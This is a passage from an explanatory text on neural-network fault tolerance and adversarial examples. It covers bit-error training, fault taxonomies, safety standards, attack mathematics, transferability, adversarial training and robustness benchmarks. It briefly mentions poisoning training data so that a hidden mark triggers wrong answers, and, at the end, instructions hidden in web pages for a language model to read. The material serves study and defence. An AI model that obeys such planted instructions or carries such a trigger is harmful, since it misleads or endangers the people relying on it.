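The limit on weights brought most of the improvement. Stutz and colleagues argued that it worked by forcing the network to use more weights. Training rewards confident answers, which need large differences between the class scores, and a network with no large weights can produce those differences only by adding up many small ones. Making the weights smaller does not by itself protect the network, because the range of values the integers represent shrinks too, and a flipped bit does proportionally as much damage.

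They checked this by rewarding less confident answers, which raised the error from 13.1% to 29.4% with weights limited to ±0.15 and 1% of bits flipped. This fits their explanation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks with only the weight limit were wrong 90% of the time when they used 2-bit weights and 12.5% of bits were flipped. Training with bit errors reduced this to 0.9%.

Earlier researchers had trained networks on the error pattern of one particular chip, a pattern that stays roughly the same at a given voltage. Stutz and colleagues found that this protection did not carry over to other patterns. A network trained on one fixed pattern, with 2.5% of its bits flipped, was wrong 7.4% of the time on that pattern but 61.6% of the time on random patterns at the same rate. Removing some of the faults a network had adapted to could also make it less accurate. Another network trained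 on a fixed pattern had an error of 7.9%, which rose to 14.1% when only some of the original flips were kept and the rate fell to 1%.

Training on a new random pattern at every step avoided much of this problem. Stutz and colleagues trained a network at a random bit error rate of 1.5% and tested it with error patterns measured on two real chips. On the first chip, whose errors were spread fairly randomly, the network was wrong 9.4% of the time with about 2.75% of bits flipped. On the second, whose errors ran along columns of the memory, it was wrong 9.0% of the time with only about 1.08% flipped. Random training therefore gave useful protection against errors along columns, but less than against randomly spread ones.

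In *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, Wu, Wang and Grama give a theoretical reason to expect training to succeed against random faults. They use PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a framework for working out how many examples are enough to find a nearly optimal model with high probability. They prove that if faults occur at random, finding the most fault-tolerant model is equivalent to an ordinary learning problem. Intuitively, each random fault can count as part of a random training example, so a network that does well on many sampled faults should do well on average on new ones from the same source. The equivalence does not hold for faults that an adversary chooses, since these need not resemble the faults in training.

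## Whether a bad input counts as a fault

The training methods described so far prepare a network for damage to its own weights and units. An engineer could just as easily disturb the inputs during training. Researchers have disagreed since at least 1989 about whether to call the result fault tolerance, though the name seems natural. The dispute is partly about words, but it can affect which remedy engineers try. Those who blame the input will try to filter it or keep attackers away from it, while those who blame the network will try to retrain it.

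### How researchers have used the word

In their study of CMAC networks, Carter and colleagues used "fault-tolerance" to refer only to tolerating changes in a network's parameters, such as its weights, or in its topology, the pattern of connections between units. They excluded "noisy or censored input data" and called the wider usage "inappropriate" and inconsistent with how specialists in fault-tolerant computing used the term.

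Without this restriction, any network that generalizes at all would count as fault tolerant to some degree, because almost every input it receives in use differs a little from its training examples. Someone could then show that a network reads smudged digits and claim that it would survive a defective chip. That inference would be unsafe for Hopfield memories, for example. They can recover a stored pattern from a noisy one, but their tolerance of manufacturing faults depends heavily on the type of fault.

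But the CMAC network also shows that faults are hard to separate from bad inputs. Its address generator, a fixed component, converts each input into a list of weights to add up. Carter and colleagues did not test this component, though they thought faults there might do the most harm, because the network would add up the wrong weights. A wrong input has the same effect. If a sensor reports 0.7 instead of 0.3, a working address generator selects the weights for 0.7. A broken one might select the same weights after a correct reading of 0.3. The output is equally wrong in both cases, but Carter's definition of a fault covers only the broken generator.

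The appeal to conventional usage was also weaker than it sounded. In 1990, *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* discussed tolerance of faulty input data and faulty hardware together. It appeared at the Fault-Tolerant Computing Symposium, a meeting of the specialists Carter's team had in mind. Its peer reviewers evidently did not think the wider usage disqualified it, though one conference paper does not establish a convention.

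Piuri took a middle position. His first class of error is an unexpected value in a signal entering a neuron, which he says can come from a fault in the sending neuron, a faulty connection, or noise from outside the system. The receiving neuron computes the same wrong sum in all three cases, so his analysis does not need to separate them. But he was writing about signals inside a network, and electrical noise on a wire is very different from a photograph that someone has altered to mislead a classifier.

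Singh, Rai and Chandra (2010) are more explicit about inputs, dividing faults into weight, node and input faults. They credit this scheme to *Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2003 paper by Chandra and a different Singh. They define an input fault as any incorrectness in the input to the machine and attribute it to external disturbance or noise. The definition is broad enough to include deliberate changes, but they don't mention an attacker as a cause.

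Their experiments covered only weights stuck at the largest or smallest magnitude in the network. Some of these faults had no effect on the output, while others caused large errors. The paper lists input faults but does not test them, so it is evidence of how some researchers used the word "fault", but not that input faults and weight faults are similar.

Galloway and colleagues cite the 2003 paper when they propose treating the input as a source of "external" faults. They also cite a 2017 review by Torres-Huitzil and Girau, *Fault and Error Tolerance in Neural Networks*. Wu and colleagues cite the same review for its abstract models of faults that occur in practice, before discussing stuck-at faults. These citations don't show that the earlier researchers had adversarial examples in mind.

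### Inputs outside the specification

One of Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria is that a network "tolerates faults in its inputs". They define an input fault as an input outside the specified set.

A network can meet this criterion by detecting and suppressing such inputs, or by staying in a safe state when they arrive. The safe state has to cover the weights as well as the output, because Kurd and Kelly assume the network may receive training samples that do not represent the task it should learn. If the network keeps learning in service, a bad sample could do harm long after the network receives it. Kurd and Kelly treat the criterion as optional because its importance depends on the application.

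Under their definition, the altered pump readings (0.88, 0.66) are a fault only if the specification excludes them. If it allows any pair of readings between 0 and 1, the readings are acceptable, and the false alarm instead violates the criterion that the network must have learned the intended function. If a false alarm could cause an accident, it would also violate the rule against hazardous outputs, which Kurd and Kelly wanted to hold regardless of the input's integrity.

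Kurd and Kelly count an input as a fault because it breaks the specification, but Galloway and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite way. They describe adversarial examples as exposing unstable behaviour on "valid bounded inputs" and suggest interpreting them as external faults, so an input can be a fault even when it meets the specification.

A simple range check catches a pump reading of 40 when the sensor can only produce values from 0 to 1, but it accepts readings of 0.88 and 0.66. A designer could tighten the check, for instance by allowing only combinations of readings that a working pump can produce. That may be possible for two sensors, but for images it would mean describing every photograph a camera might take, which is about as hard as the recognition task itself.

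### External faults and vulnerabilities

The taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues provides a more careful way to settle the question, though it was not written for neural networks. It grew out of a committee that two groups of computing specialists formed in 1980, and its early versions appeared at the same symposium series as the 1990 paper. A 1992 book from the committee's work added intentional malicious faults as a class. Carter's team published in 1989, so even if they described the convention of their day correctly, it later changed.

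The taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises during development or use, inside or outside the system, and with or without malicious intent. Each viewpoint has two options, which gives 256 combinations, and Avižienis and colleagues considered 31 of them likely. The external faults include radiation, power disturbances, "noisy input lines", attacks and users' mistakes, so a bad input can count as a fault under this taxonomy.

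Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. They state that a vulnerability must already be present for an external fault to cause an error, though they later soften this to "usually". For example, if radiation corrupts a chip because the chip lacks shielding, the radiation is the external fault and the missing shielding is the vulnerability, even if the designer left it out to save money.

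Their example from software is closer to the case of adversarial examples. An exploit is a script that takes advantage of a software flaw, such as an unchecked buffer, an area of memory that a program fills without checking that the data fits. Using the exploit is an external, malicious fault. The unchecked buffer is an internal fault that a programmer introduced by mistake during development. A single break-in therefore involves two faults, with different causes and often different people responsible.

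An attack on the pump network follows the same steps:

1. During training, the network acquires weights that make its output change steeply with the readings. This is the vulnerability.
2. An attacker changes the readings from (1, 0.5) to (0.88, 0.66). This is the external fault.
3. The hidden units output the wrong values. These are errors.
4. The sum s falls from 1 to −0.28 and the network reports "alarm". This is the failure.

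The attacker moved the readings by a distance of only 0.2, but the sum fell by 1.28. The same move would not have changed the decision of a network with a gentler slope or a boundary further from these readings.

Adversarial examples fit the taxonomy well but not perfectly. Avižienis and colleagues list three goals of malicious faults: to disrupt or halt a service, to obtain confidential information, and to modify the system improperly. An adversarial example doesn't modify the system and need not reveal any information. Its goal is closest to disruption, although the network keeps running and may give its wrong answer with high confidence. Its result fits more clearly into their category of "content failures", in which a system delivers the wrong information.

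An "intact" network still has the weights and units that training gave it. Under the vulnerability rule, however, it can have internal faults in the taxonomy's wider sense, because training itself can leave a flaw.

### Valid inputs and design defects

A serious objection is that the input shouldn't be called a fault if the flaw was in the network all along. The altered photograph may contain only permitted pixel values, the camera and the memory may work perfectly, and the network may compute exactly the function it learned. A person looking at the picture sees a panda. If a calculator gave the wrong answer to 7 × 8, people would blame the calculator's design rather than the input.

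The taxonomy partly supports this objection. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "activation pattern" for an input that activates a dormant internal fault. The input itself need not be faulty. 7 × 8 is an activation pattern for the bad calculator, and so is a long but genuine surname that overflows an unchecked buffer. An adversarial example could be one too, in which case the only fault is the design defect.

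Whether there is a second fault depends on how the input came about. Consider two pumps that are both running normally, with sensors that send (0.88, 0.66) to the network:

- At one pump, these are the true values. Nothing has disturbed the input, and the false alarm is entirely the fault of the network.
- At the other, the true values are (1, 0.5), and someone has altered the signal on its way to the network. The network still has a defect, but there is also a fault at the input.

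The two networks receive identical numbers and give identical wrong answers. Only in the second case were the numbers changed from the original readings, so the change counts as the fault, rather than the resulting pair of numbers. This agrees with the usual definition of an adversarial example as an altered version of an input that the classifier got right.

The calculator's input has no such original, because nobody produced 7 × 8 by disturbing a different calculation. The same is true of an ordinary photograph that a network misclassifies, so the objection is correct in that case. If every misclassified input counted as a fault, no misclassification could be the network's own error.

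The case is harder when someone alters the world instead of the signal, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. Someone has still changed an original, the sign without its sticker, but the camera captures the altered sign accurately and a driver would recognise it. Because no signal is corrupt, checking the camera and its cable would reveal nothing. In such cases the design defect is the more useful of the two faults to look for.

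The objection also assumes that we can specify a correct design. For a calculator, the rules of arithmetic are a complete specification. Nobody has comparable rules for recognising a panda, which is one reason to train a network from examples. The examples are only a partial specification, so a network can match every one of them and still fail on a slightly altered copy of one.

Avižienis and colleagues allow for this problem by defining failure against the system's purpose rather than its written specification. A system that obeys its specification but does not serve its purpose reveals a "specification fault". An adversarial example may also reveal one. If the developers never asked for resistance to small changes in the input, through either the training data or the training objective, the defect lies partly in what they asked for. The defect is in the weights if they did ask for it and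 training failed to provide it. It is often hard to tell which is the case, and Avižienis and colleagues admit that even whether a failure has occurred can be "subjective and disputable".

The language of tolerance is still useful even if we accept the objection in full. In the taxonomy, fault tolerance covers faults of any class, including those that developers introduce. As long as nobody can remove every flaw from a trained network, engineers need to know how large a disturbance it can tolerate, which is a property of the network just like the number of units it can lose.

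An adversarial attack usually involves two faults, one in the input and one in what the network has learned. An engineer who sees only the input fault may install a filter that removes one kind of alteration but leaves the network open to others. Seeing only the fault in the network may lead to months of retraining when a lock on the sensor cabinet would have kept the attacker out.

### Two ways to divide faults

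The examples so far differ in where the disturbance acts and in whether anyone chose it. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | By chance | Chosen by an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the network** | Radiation flips a bit in a stored weight | An attacker heats a memory chip to corrupt the weights |
| **At the input** | Electrical noise shifts a sensor reading | An attacker shifts the reading to cause a false alarm |

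The memory attack adapts an example from Avižienis and colleagues, who mention heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that bypass its security.

The table groups faults by which numbers change, the weights or the inputs. Their distinction between internal and external faults depends instead on where a fault originates, so both radiation and the hairdryer would count as external, although the damage appears in the network's own memory. A chip that deteriorates with age would be an internal fault. The table's grouping is more useful for someone testing a network, because a corrupted weight has the same effect on the output whether radiation or an ageing chip corrupted it.

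Whether a fault is internal or in the input also depends on what counts as the system. A broken camera is an internal fault of a car but an input fault of the network that analyses the camera's pictures. The car's engineers can repair the camera or add another one, but the network's developers have to assume that the network will sometimes receive a bad picture.

The columns matter because an opponent can look for the worst case, which random noise usually does not produce. At (1, 0.5), the readings are about 0.16 from the boundary, and the pump network reports a false alarm if they cross it. Suppose noise moves them by 0.2 in a random direction. Only directions within about 39 degrees of the shortest route cross the boundary, so the noise causes a false alarm about 21% of the time. An attacker who knows the network can choose the right direction and cause a false alarm every time with a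 change of the same size.

Wu and colleagues also separate random from adversarial faults, and they apply their theory to networks that lose some of their parts. "Adversarial" can therefore describe damage to the network as well as inputs, so a network can face a malicious opponent in either row.

Attackers also differ in how much they control. Someone who heats the memory with a hairdryer can choose when to damage it but has little control over which bits flip. An attacker who can pick a single bit, as in the attacks that ruined several language models, can do far more harm with a much smaller fault. The right-hand column therefore covers a wide range of threats, and anyone who claims that a network withstands attacks has to specify what the attacker can change and how precisely.

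Some attacks fall into more than one cell. For example, an attacker may slip misleading examples into the training data so that the network learns to give a wrong answer whenever a certain mark appears in a picture. The disturbance enters through the data but leaves a flaw in the weights. Avižienis and colleagues classify hidden malicious functions of this kind, along with Trojan horses and trapdoors, as faults introduced during development. When the attacker later shows the network a picture with the mark, the picture is an input fault that exploits the vulnerability the attacker created.

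### Safety standards and the AI Act

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the system's intended function is insufficient, either because the specification is incomplete or because the system doesn't perform well enough in some conditions.

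Suppose a car uses a neural network to brake for pedestrians. If a memory fault corrupts a weight and the car fails to brake, ISO 26262 covers the problem. If every component works as built but the network misses a pedestrian against a low sun, ISO 21448 covers it. ISO 26262 also covers a broken camera, even though the network's developers would see that as an input fault. This division resembles the objection about valid inputs, since it separates a system that has broken from one that was never good enough.

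Neither standard is mainly about attackers. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which the car industry covers in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. If someone designs a sticker to make the network misread a road sign, the attack is a security matter, but the weakness it exploits may well be an insufficiency of the kind ISO 21448 addresses. Safety and security engineers could each assume that the other team was dealing with that weakness.

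ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and insufficient outputs in a vehicle's AI components. A developer who follows it therefore has to consider both a corrupted weight and a network that handles a difficult scene badly.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats accidental faults and deliberate attacks separately. Article 15(4) requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or in its environment, and mentions redundancy, including backup plans, as one way to achieve this. Article 15(5) covers attempts by unauthorised people to alter a system's behaviour by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It explicitly mentions adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

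Under this scheme, a wrong reading falls under paragraph 4 if the sensor has drifted and under paragraph 5 if an attacker caused it. The two vehicle standards would separate a corrupted weight from a misleading scene, roughly along the rows of the table, while the Act puts accidental versions of both in one paragraph and deliberate attacks in another. The Act's division is the better guide to testing. The pump network fails whenever an attacker chooses the direction of a disturbance of size 0.2, even though it withstands nearly four out of five random ones, which might suggest that it is resilient to faults.

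## Why a chosen input defeats protection against damaged parts

In the pump network, which has only two inputs, an attacker's change did more harm than random noise of the same size. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, so a disturbance of a size that is harmless when random can be disastrous when an attacker chooses it.

### A unit with 10,000 inputs

A simple example is a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs one class if the sum is positive and another if it is negative. Its 10,000 inputs are the pixel values of an image, each between −1 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. For one image the sum is 0.5, and the positive class is correct.

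If one weight drops to zero, the sum changes by at most 0.01, because no pixel value is larger than 1. The unit would tolerate the loss of any 49 weights, since together they contribute at most 0.49 to the sum.

Now suppose all the weights are undamaged, but noise raises or lowers every pixel by 0.01 at random. Each pixel shifts the sum up or down by 0.0001, and most of these shifts cancel. The typical total is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. Only a shift 50 times that size could change the answer, and the chance of a shift that large is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰.

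An attacker who knows the weights can prevent the cancelling by lowering every pixel with a positive weight and raising every pixel with a negative one. All 10,000 shifts then lower the sum, by a total of 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5.

| Disturbance | Shift in the sum | Report |
|---|---|---|
| One lost weight | at most 0.01 | right |
| Every pixel changes by 0.01 at random | typically 0.01 | right |
| Every pixel changes by 0.01 in a chosen direction | 1.0 | wrong |

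If the image uses 256 brightness levels, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart on this scale. Moving every pixel by one level would shift the sum by 0.78, which is enough to change the class.

### How the shift depends on the weights

If wᵢ is the weight for pixel i and δᵢ is the change to that pixel, the sum shifts by Σ wᵢδᵢ. When no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by changing each one by the full ε in the harmful direction, so

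largest shift = ε × Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

The L1 norm ‖w‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the weights. In the example it is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so changes of 0.01 give a shift of 1.0.

If the limit applies instead to the L2 norm of the whole change, and its value is r, the best attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight:

largest shift = r × √(Σ wᵢ²) = r‖w‖₂

Here ‖w‖₂ is 1, so the image lies 0.5 from the boundary in L2 distance. The effect of random noise depends on the same norm. If every pixel changes by ε with a random sign, the shift has mean zero and variance ε² Σ wᵢ², so its typical size is ε‖w‖₂ = 0.01.

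The chosen changes are therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ = 100 times as harmful as random ones of the same size. With n inputs, this ratio is at most √n, which it reaches when all the weights have the same magnitude. Early fault-tolerance researchers wanted units to spread their computation evenly in this way.

If a single weight of 100 replaced all 10,000 small ones, the L1 norm would still be 100, so an attacker could still shift the sum by 1.0 with an input change of 0.01. But losing that weight could now shift the sum by as much as 100. Using many small weights instead of one large one reduces the harm from losing a weight 10,000-fold, but it doesn't reduce the harm from a chosen input.

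A unit with many inputs is not necessarily vulnerable, because its margin may also grow with the number of inputs. If each pixel contributed 0.001 in the right direction, the sum would be 10, and an attack that lowered it by 1.0 would fail. The attack in the example succeeds because thousands of contributions nearly cancel, leaving a sum of 0.5.

### Three copies of the same mistake

Suppose a designer builds three copies of the unit and takes a majority vote, as in triple modular redundancy. If a faulty weight makes one copy's sum wildly wrong, the other two outvote it. But if an attacker alters the image, all three copies receive the altered version and calculate −0.5, so the vote gives the wrong answer.

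Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes all the redundant copies fail together. Adding copies does not help, and neither does error correction in the memory, because every stored weight is already correct. The unanimous vote may reassure an operator, since disagreement between the copies is the usual sign of a fault.

Separately trained units might not fail on the same inputs. Suppose the three units have unrelated weights, still of size 0.01, and each has a margin of 0.5. An attack designed for one unit acts like random noise on the other two, so the vote is right. But an attacker who knows all three can change each pixel in the direction that pushes at least two of them toward the wrong answer. On average, three quarters of the changes push each unit the wrong way and one quarter push it the right way, so the net shift is half the maximum. Changes just above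 0.01 are enough to make all three wrong. Identical copies required changes just above 0.005, so using unrelated weights only doubles the required size.

Units that learn the same task probably have related weights. If two of them have the same sign on 80% of their weights, an attack that uses changes of 0.01 and is designed for one unit shifts the other by 0.6, which is enough for the attack to work on it too.

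### From a single unit to deep networks

Over a short enough distance, a deep network's output changes almost in proportion to each input, even though the network is not linear. Backpropagation can find how steeply the output depends on each input, just as it does for each weight. With these slopes in place of a linear model's weights, the shift is roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope for input i, and the largest shift for a given ε is roughly ε‖g‖₁.

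At (1, 0.5), the pump network's slopes are 4 and −5, which have an L1 norm of 9 and an L2 norm of about 6.4. The ratio of the norms is 1.4, close to the maximum of √2 for two inputs, which is why random noise was still fairly dangerous there.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep networks. The researchers took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change in L2 norm that would produce a particular wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried in every network, and the altered images were hard to distinguish from the originals.

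On MNIST's handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 of the pixel range reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times larger made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space, too rare for random noise to hit but present near almost every image.

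*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the cause was much simpler. Designers prefer nearly linear units, such as rectified linear ones, because they are easier to train. Many small changes add up in these units, just as they do in the 10,000-input unit. If so, the sign of each slope should be enough to build an attack without a lengthy search.

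They tested this on MNIST with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, a deep network made of linear pieces, was wrong 89.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. When they moved an image steadily in the attack direction, the class scores changed in almost straight lines, and the answers stayed wrong over a wide range of distances. This is good evidence, at least for these networks, that adversarial examples aren't confined to tiny pockets, because an attacker needed only the right direction and not a precise point.

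### Measuring the gap between noise and attack

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated how far an image has to move before its class changes. If the shortest distance is r and the image has d dimensions (one for each input value), the distance in a random direction is roughly √d × r. For the 10,000-input unit, the shortest distance is 0.5 and the distance in a random direction is about 50.

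They also studied attackers who can choose the worst change only within a randomly selected set of m directions. The distance is then about √(d/m) × r, or 5 for the 10,000-input unit if m is 100. An attacker who controls only 1% of the directions needs a change ten times as large as the smallest possible one, which may still be too small to see in a large photograph.

For nonlinear networks, the proof requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat near the image, and flatter when the attacker controls fewer directions. Fawzi and colleagues compared their formula with measurements on four networks, including two ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. With m between 1% and 100% of d, the average measured distance was within 10% of the prediction. They did not test a single random direction, so the claim of a √d gap for pure noise in deep networks relies more on the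 theory.

The exact ratio also depends on how much risk is acceptable. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, for which √d is 50, could withstand random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change. The figure is lower than 50 because the paper used a stricter test, allowing noise to change the class at most 1% of the time.

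### How far separately trained networks fail together

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained three networks. Networks A and B differed in size but learned from the same half. Network C had the same design as A but learned from the other half. The table shows how often each network misclassified adversarial examples made for A.

| Network | Smallest change that misleads A (about 0.06) | Same change enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of 0.1 |
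|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| B | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| C | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes move an image only just across A's boundary, so a slightly different boundary is often enough for B or C to classify the image correctly. With the larger changes, A and B were both wrong on 98% of the images, so a majority vote could almost never have given the right answer. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with enlarged examples made for C misleading A 27% of the time and B 50%.

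Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. The ensemble was wrong on 91.1% of adversarial examples designed against all twelve networks and on 87.9% of those designed against just one, so the other eleven provided very little protection. However, the tests used the same large ε of 0.25, and the results in the table suggest that smaller changes would have transferred less well.

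In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a more modern network. They attacked an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the successful examples on four copies retrained from different random starting points. Many of the smallest successful changes hardly affected the copies' outputs. Most changes above a certain size affected the copies too.

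Crawford and colleagues call the model-specific cases "adversarial bugs". When they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured examples designed not to transfer, about 86% returned to their original class, whereas 95% of the examples made with an ordinary attack kept the wrong class.

Retraining therefore gives some protection against small attacks designed for a single network, but much less against larger ones. An attacker who can target all the networks together has a further advantage.

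### Why different networks share a weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. In one test, they gave adversarial examples made for a maxout network to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, agreed with the maxout network only 54.3% of the time.

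*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this linear explanation "currently generally accepted" and proposed a rival based on the tilt of the boundary. Petersen and Zech show why the angle between the classifier's boundary and the true one matters when both are linear. Any image closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one has adversarial examples. If the boundaries meet at a large angle, even images closer to the true boundary can have adversarial examples.

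*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear within small regions of its input space, and its slopes change at the borders between them. In its strict form, the explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region. The study found that they did not, and that the attack direction crossed more borders than random directions did. These findings refute the strict form, but a looser version remains plausible because slopes can change at a border without changing sign, and then the small effects still add up.

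Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the weakness comes from the data. Images contain patterns that help predict the right class but are so faint that a small change can reverse them. People do not notice these patterns, but a network uses them because training rewards anything that improves its accuracy. Networks trained on similar images would learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

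Their main experiment, which Crawford and colleagues repeated, worked as follows:

1. Alter each training image slightly until a trained network assigns it to some other class.
2. Relabel the image with that class, so that a picture of a dog might now have the label "cat".
3. Train a new network on only these images and test it on ordinary ones.

The training labels look wrong to a person. The new network still classified ordinary test images well, so the alterations must have contained information that helps identify cats.

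This is strong evidence that some adversarial changes work through predictive but fragile features, though not that all do. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on examples that did not transfer, it did not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

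The linear and feature explanations are compatible. A faint pattern across thousands of pixels can be a useful clue, and a nearly linear network will add up the pattern's many small parts. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that model-specific flaws account for many of the remaining adversarial examples, especially when the changes are very small.

### Training against the worst input

If ordinary training rewards fragile clues, one remedy is to change the reward. Adversarial training seeks the weights w that solve

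minimise over w: the average over examples of [ the largest error(w, x + δ, y) for any δ no larger than ε ]

Here x is a training input and y is its correct label. The inner problem is to find the worst allowed change to the input, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that even this change does little harm. Training with random faults has no such inner problem, because it lowers the average error over those faults rather than searching for the worst one.

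For a linear unit, the inner problem can be solved exactly by subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from the margin. Suppose that 100 pixels supply 0.4 of the example's sum of 0.5, and the other 9,900 supply 0.1. If training reduces those 9,900 weights to zero, the margin falls to 0.4, but the L1 norm falls from 100 to 1. An attacker would then have to change each of the remaining 100 pixels by 0.4, instead of changing all 10,000 by 0.005. But the unit no longer uses the 9,900 weak clues, so it will misclassify some ordinary images that it would have classified correctly with them.

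In a deep network, the inner problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so developers approximate it with one or more steps along the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of ordinary images and adversarial images made with a single step. Its error rate on their fast attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two types of noise. Random changes mostly cancel, as they do in the 10,000-input unit, so noise seldom produces anything like an attack.

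The 17.9% figure came from the same kind of attack that the network had trained on, and a stronger attack might have done more damage. This problem was common. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Most of the original robustness claims were more than ten percentage points too high.

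Protection against one type of change may also fail against another. The same review describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, and the worst-case result across attacks was below random guessing.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound proves that no attack within a calculated distance can change the answer, which a failed attack does not prove. For the 10,000-input unit, the bound is exact and equals 0.5/100 = 0.005 per pixel.

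Szegedy and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which each layer of a deep network could magnify a change in its input, measured in L2 norm. They multiplied these factors to get an upper bound on the magnification of the whole network, much as El Mhamdi and Guerraoui multiplied weights and slopes to bound the effect of failed neurons. If the product is L and the right class leads by a margin M, no change to the input with an L2 norm below M/(√2 × L) can alter the answer.

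Such a bound can be correct but almost useless. For an early ImageNet network with eight main layers, the published factors range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Even with a margin of 10, the guarantee would cover only changes smaller than about 0.000009. The network is probably much more stable than this, because one input is unlikely to cause the maximum magnification in every layer. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large factors during training, which would strengthen the guarantee.

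### Robust accuracy in 2026

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when every image is attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model on each test, and its last column gives the best ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered images.

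| Test | Largest change | Unaltered images | Under attack | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 norm of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per pixel value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On the first CIFAR-10 test, the model misclassifies about 6 of every 100 images before an attack and about 25 under attack. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the range of each pixel value. Comparing this model with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because their designs differ. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 percentage points for the first CIFAR-10 test and 8.5 for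 ImageNet.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% on CIFAR-10 with the same 8/255 limit, for a model trained without adversarial examples. Because that model behaves randomly, its developers used a version of AutoAttack that averages over repeated runs, so the result is not directly comparable with the leaderboard. The result also needs independent testing, because earlier defences often turned out weaker than claimed.

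Perfect robust accuracy may be impossible under these rules. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained CIFAR-10 models and predicted that larger models and more data would slowly raise robust accuracy until it leveled off at about 90%. From a small test, it estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

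A model can also be robust to small changes without categorizing things as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model matched people's choices only about half the time on pictures made to set it against another model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because one of the two models had to be wrong each time. Seventeen other robust models that were not used to make the pictures provide a better comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

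### Multimodal and language models

Models that accept both pictures and text share the weakness of image classifiers, because a picture gives an attacker thousands of values to adjust. *Auto-ART* cites work that found systematic vulnerabilities in multimodal agents, which are language models that look at images and operate software. Altered inputs interfered with how the agents connected words to parts of an image and how they used their tools.

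An attacker cannot change a word by 0.01, but can reword a request or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Developers train language models to resist such inputs, but some still work. The size of a change to a text is also hard to measure, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting the whole sentence may leave its meaning intact. Robust accuracy "up to ε" therefore has no simple equivalent for text.

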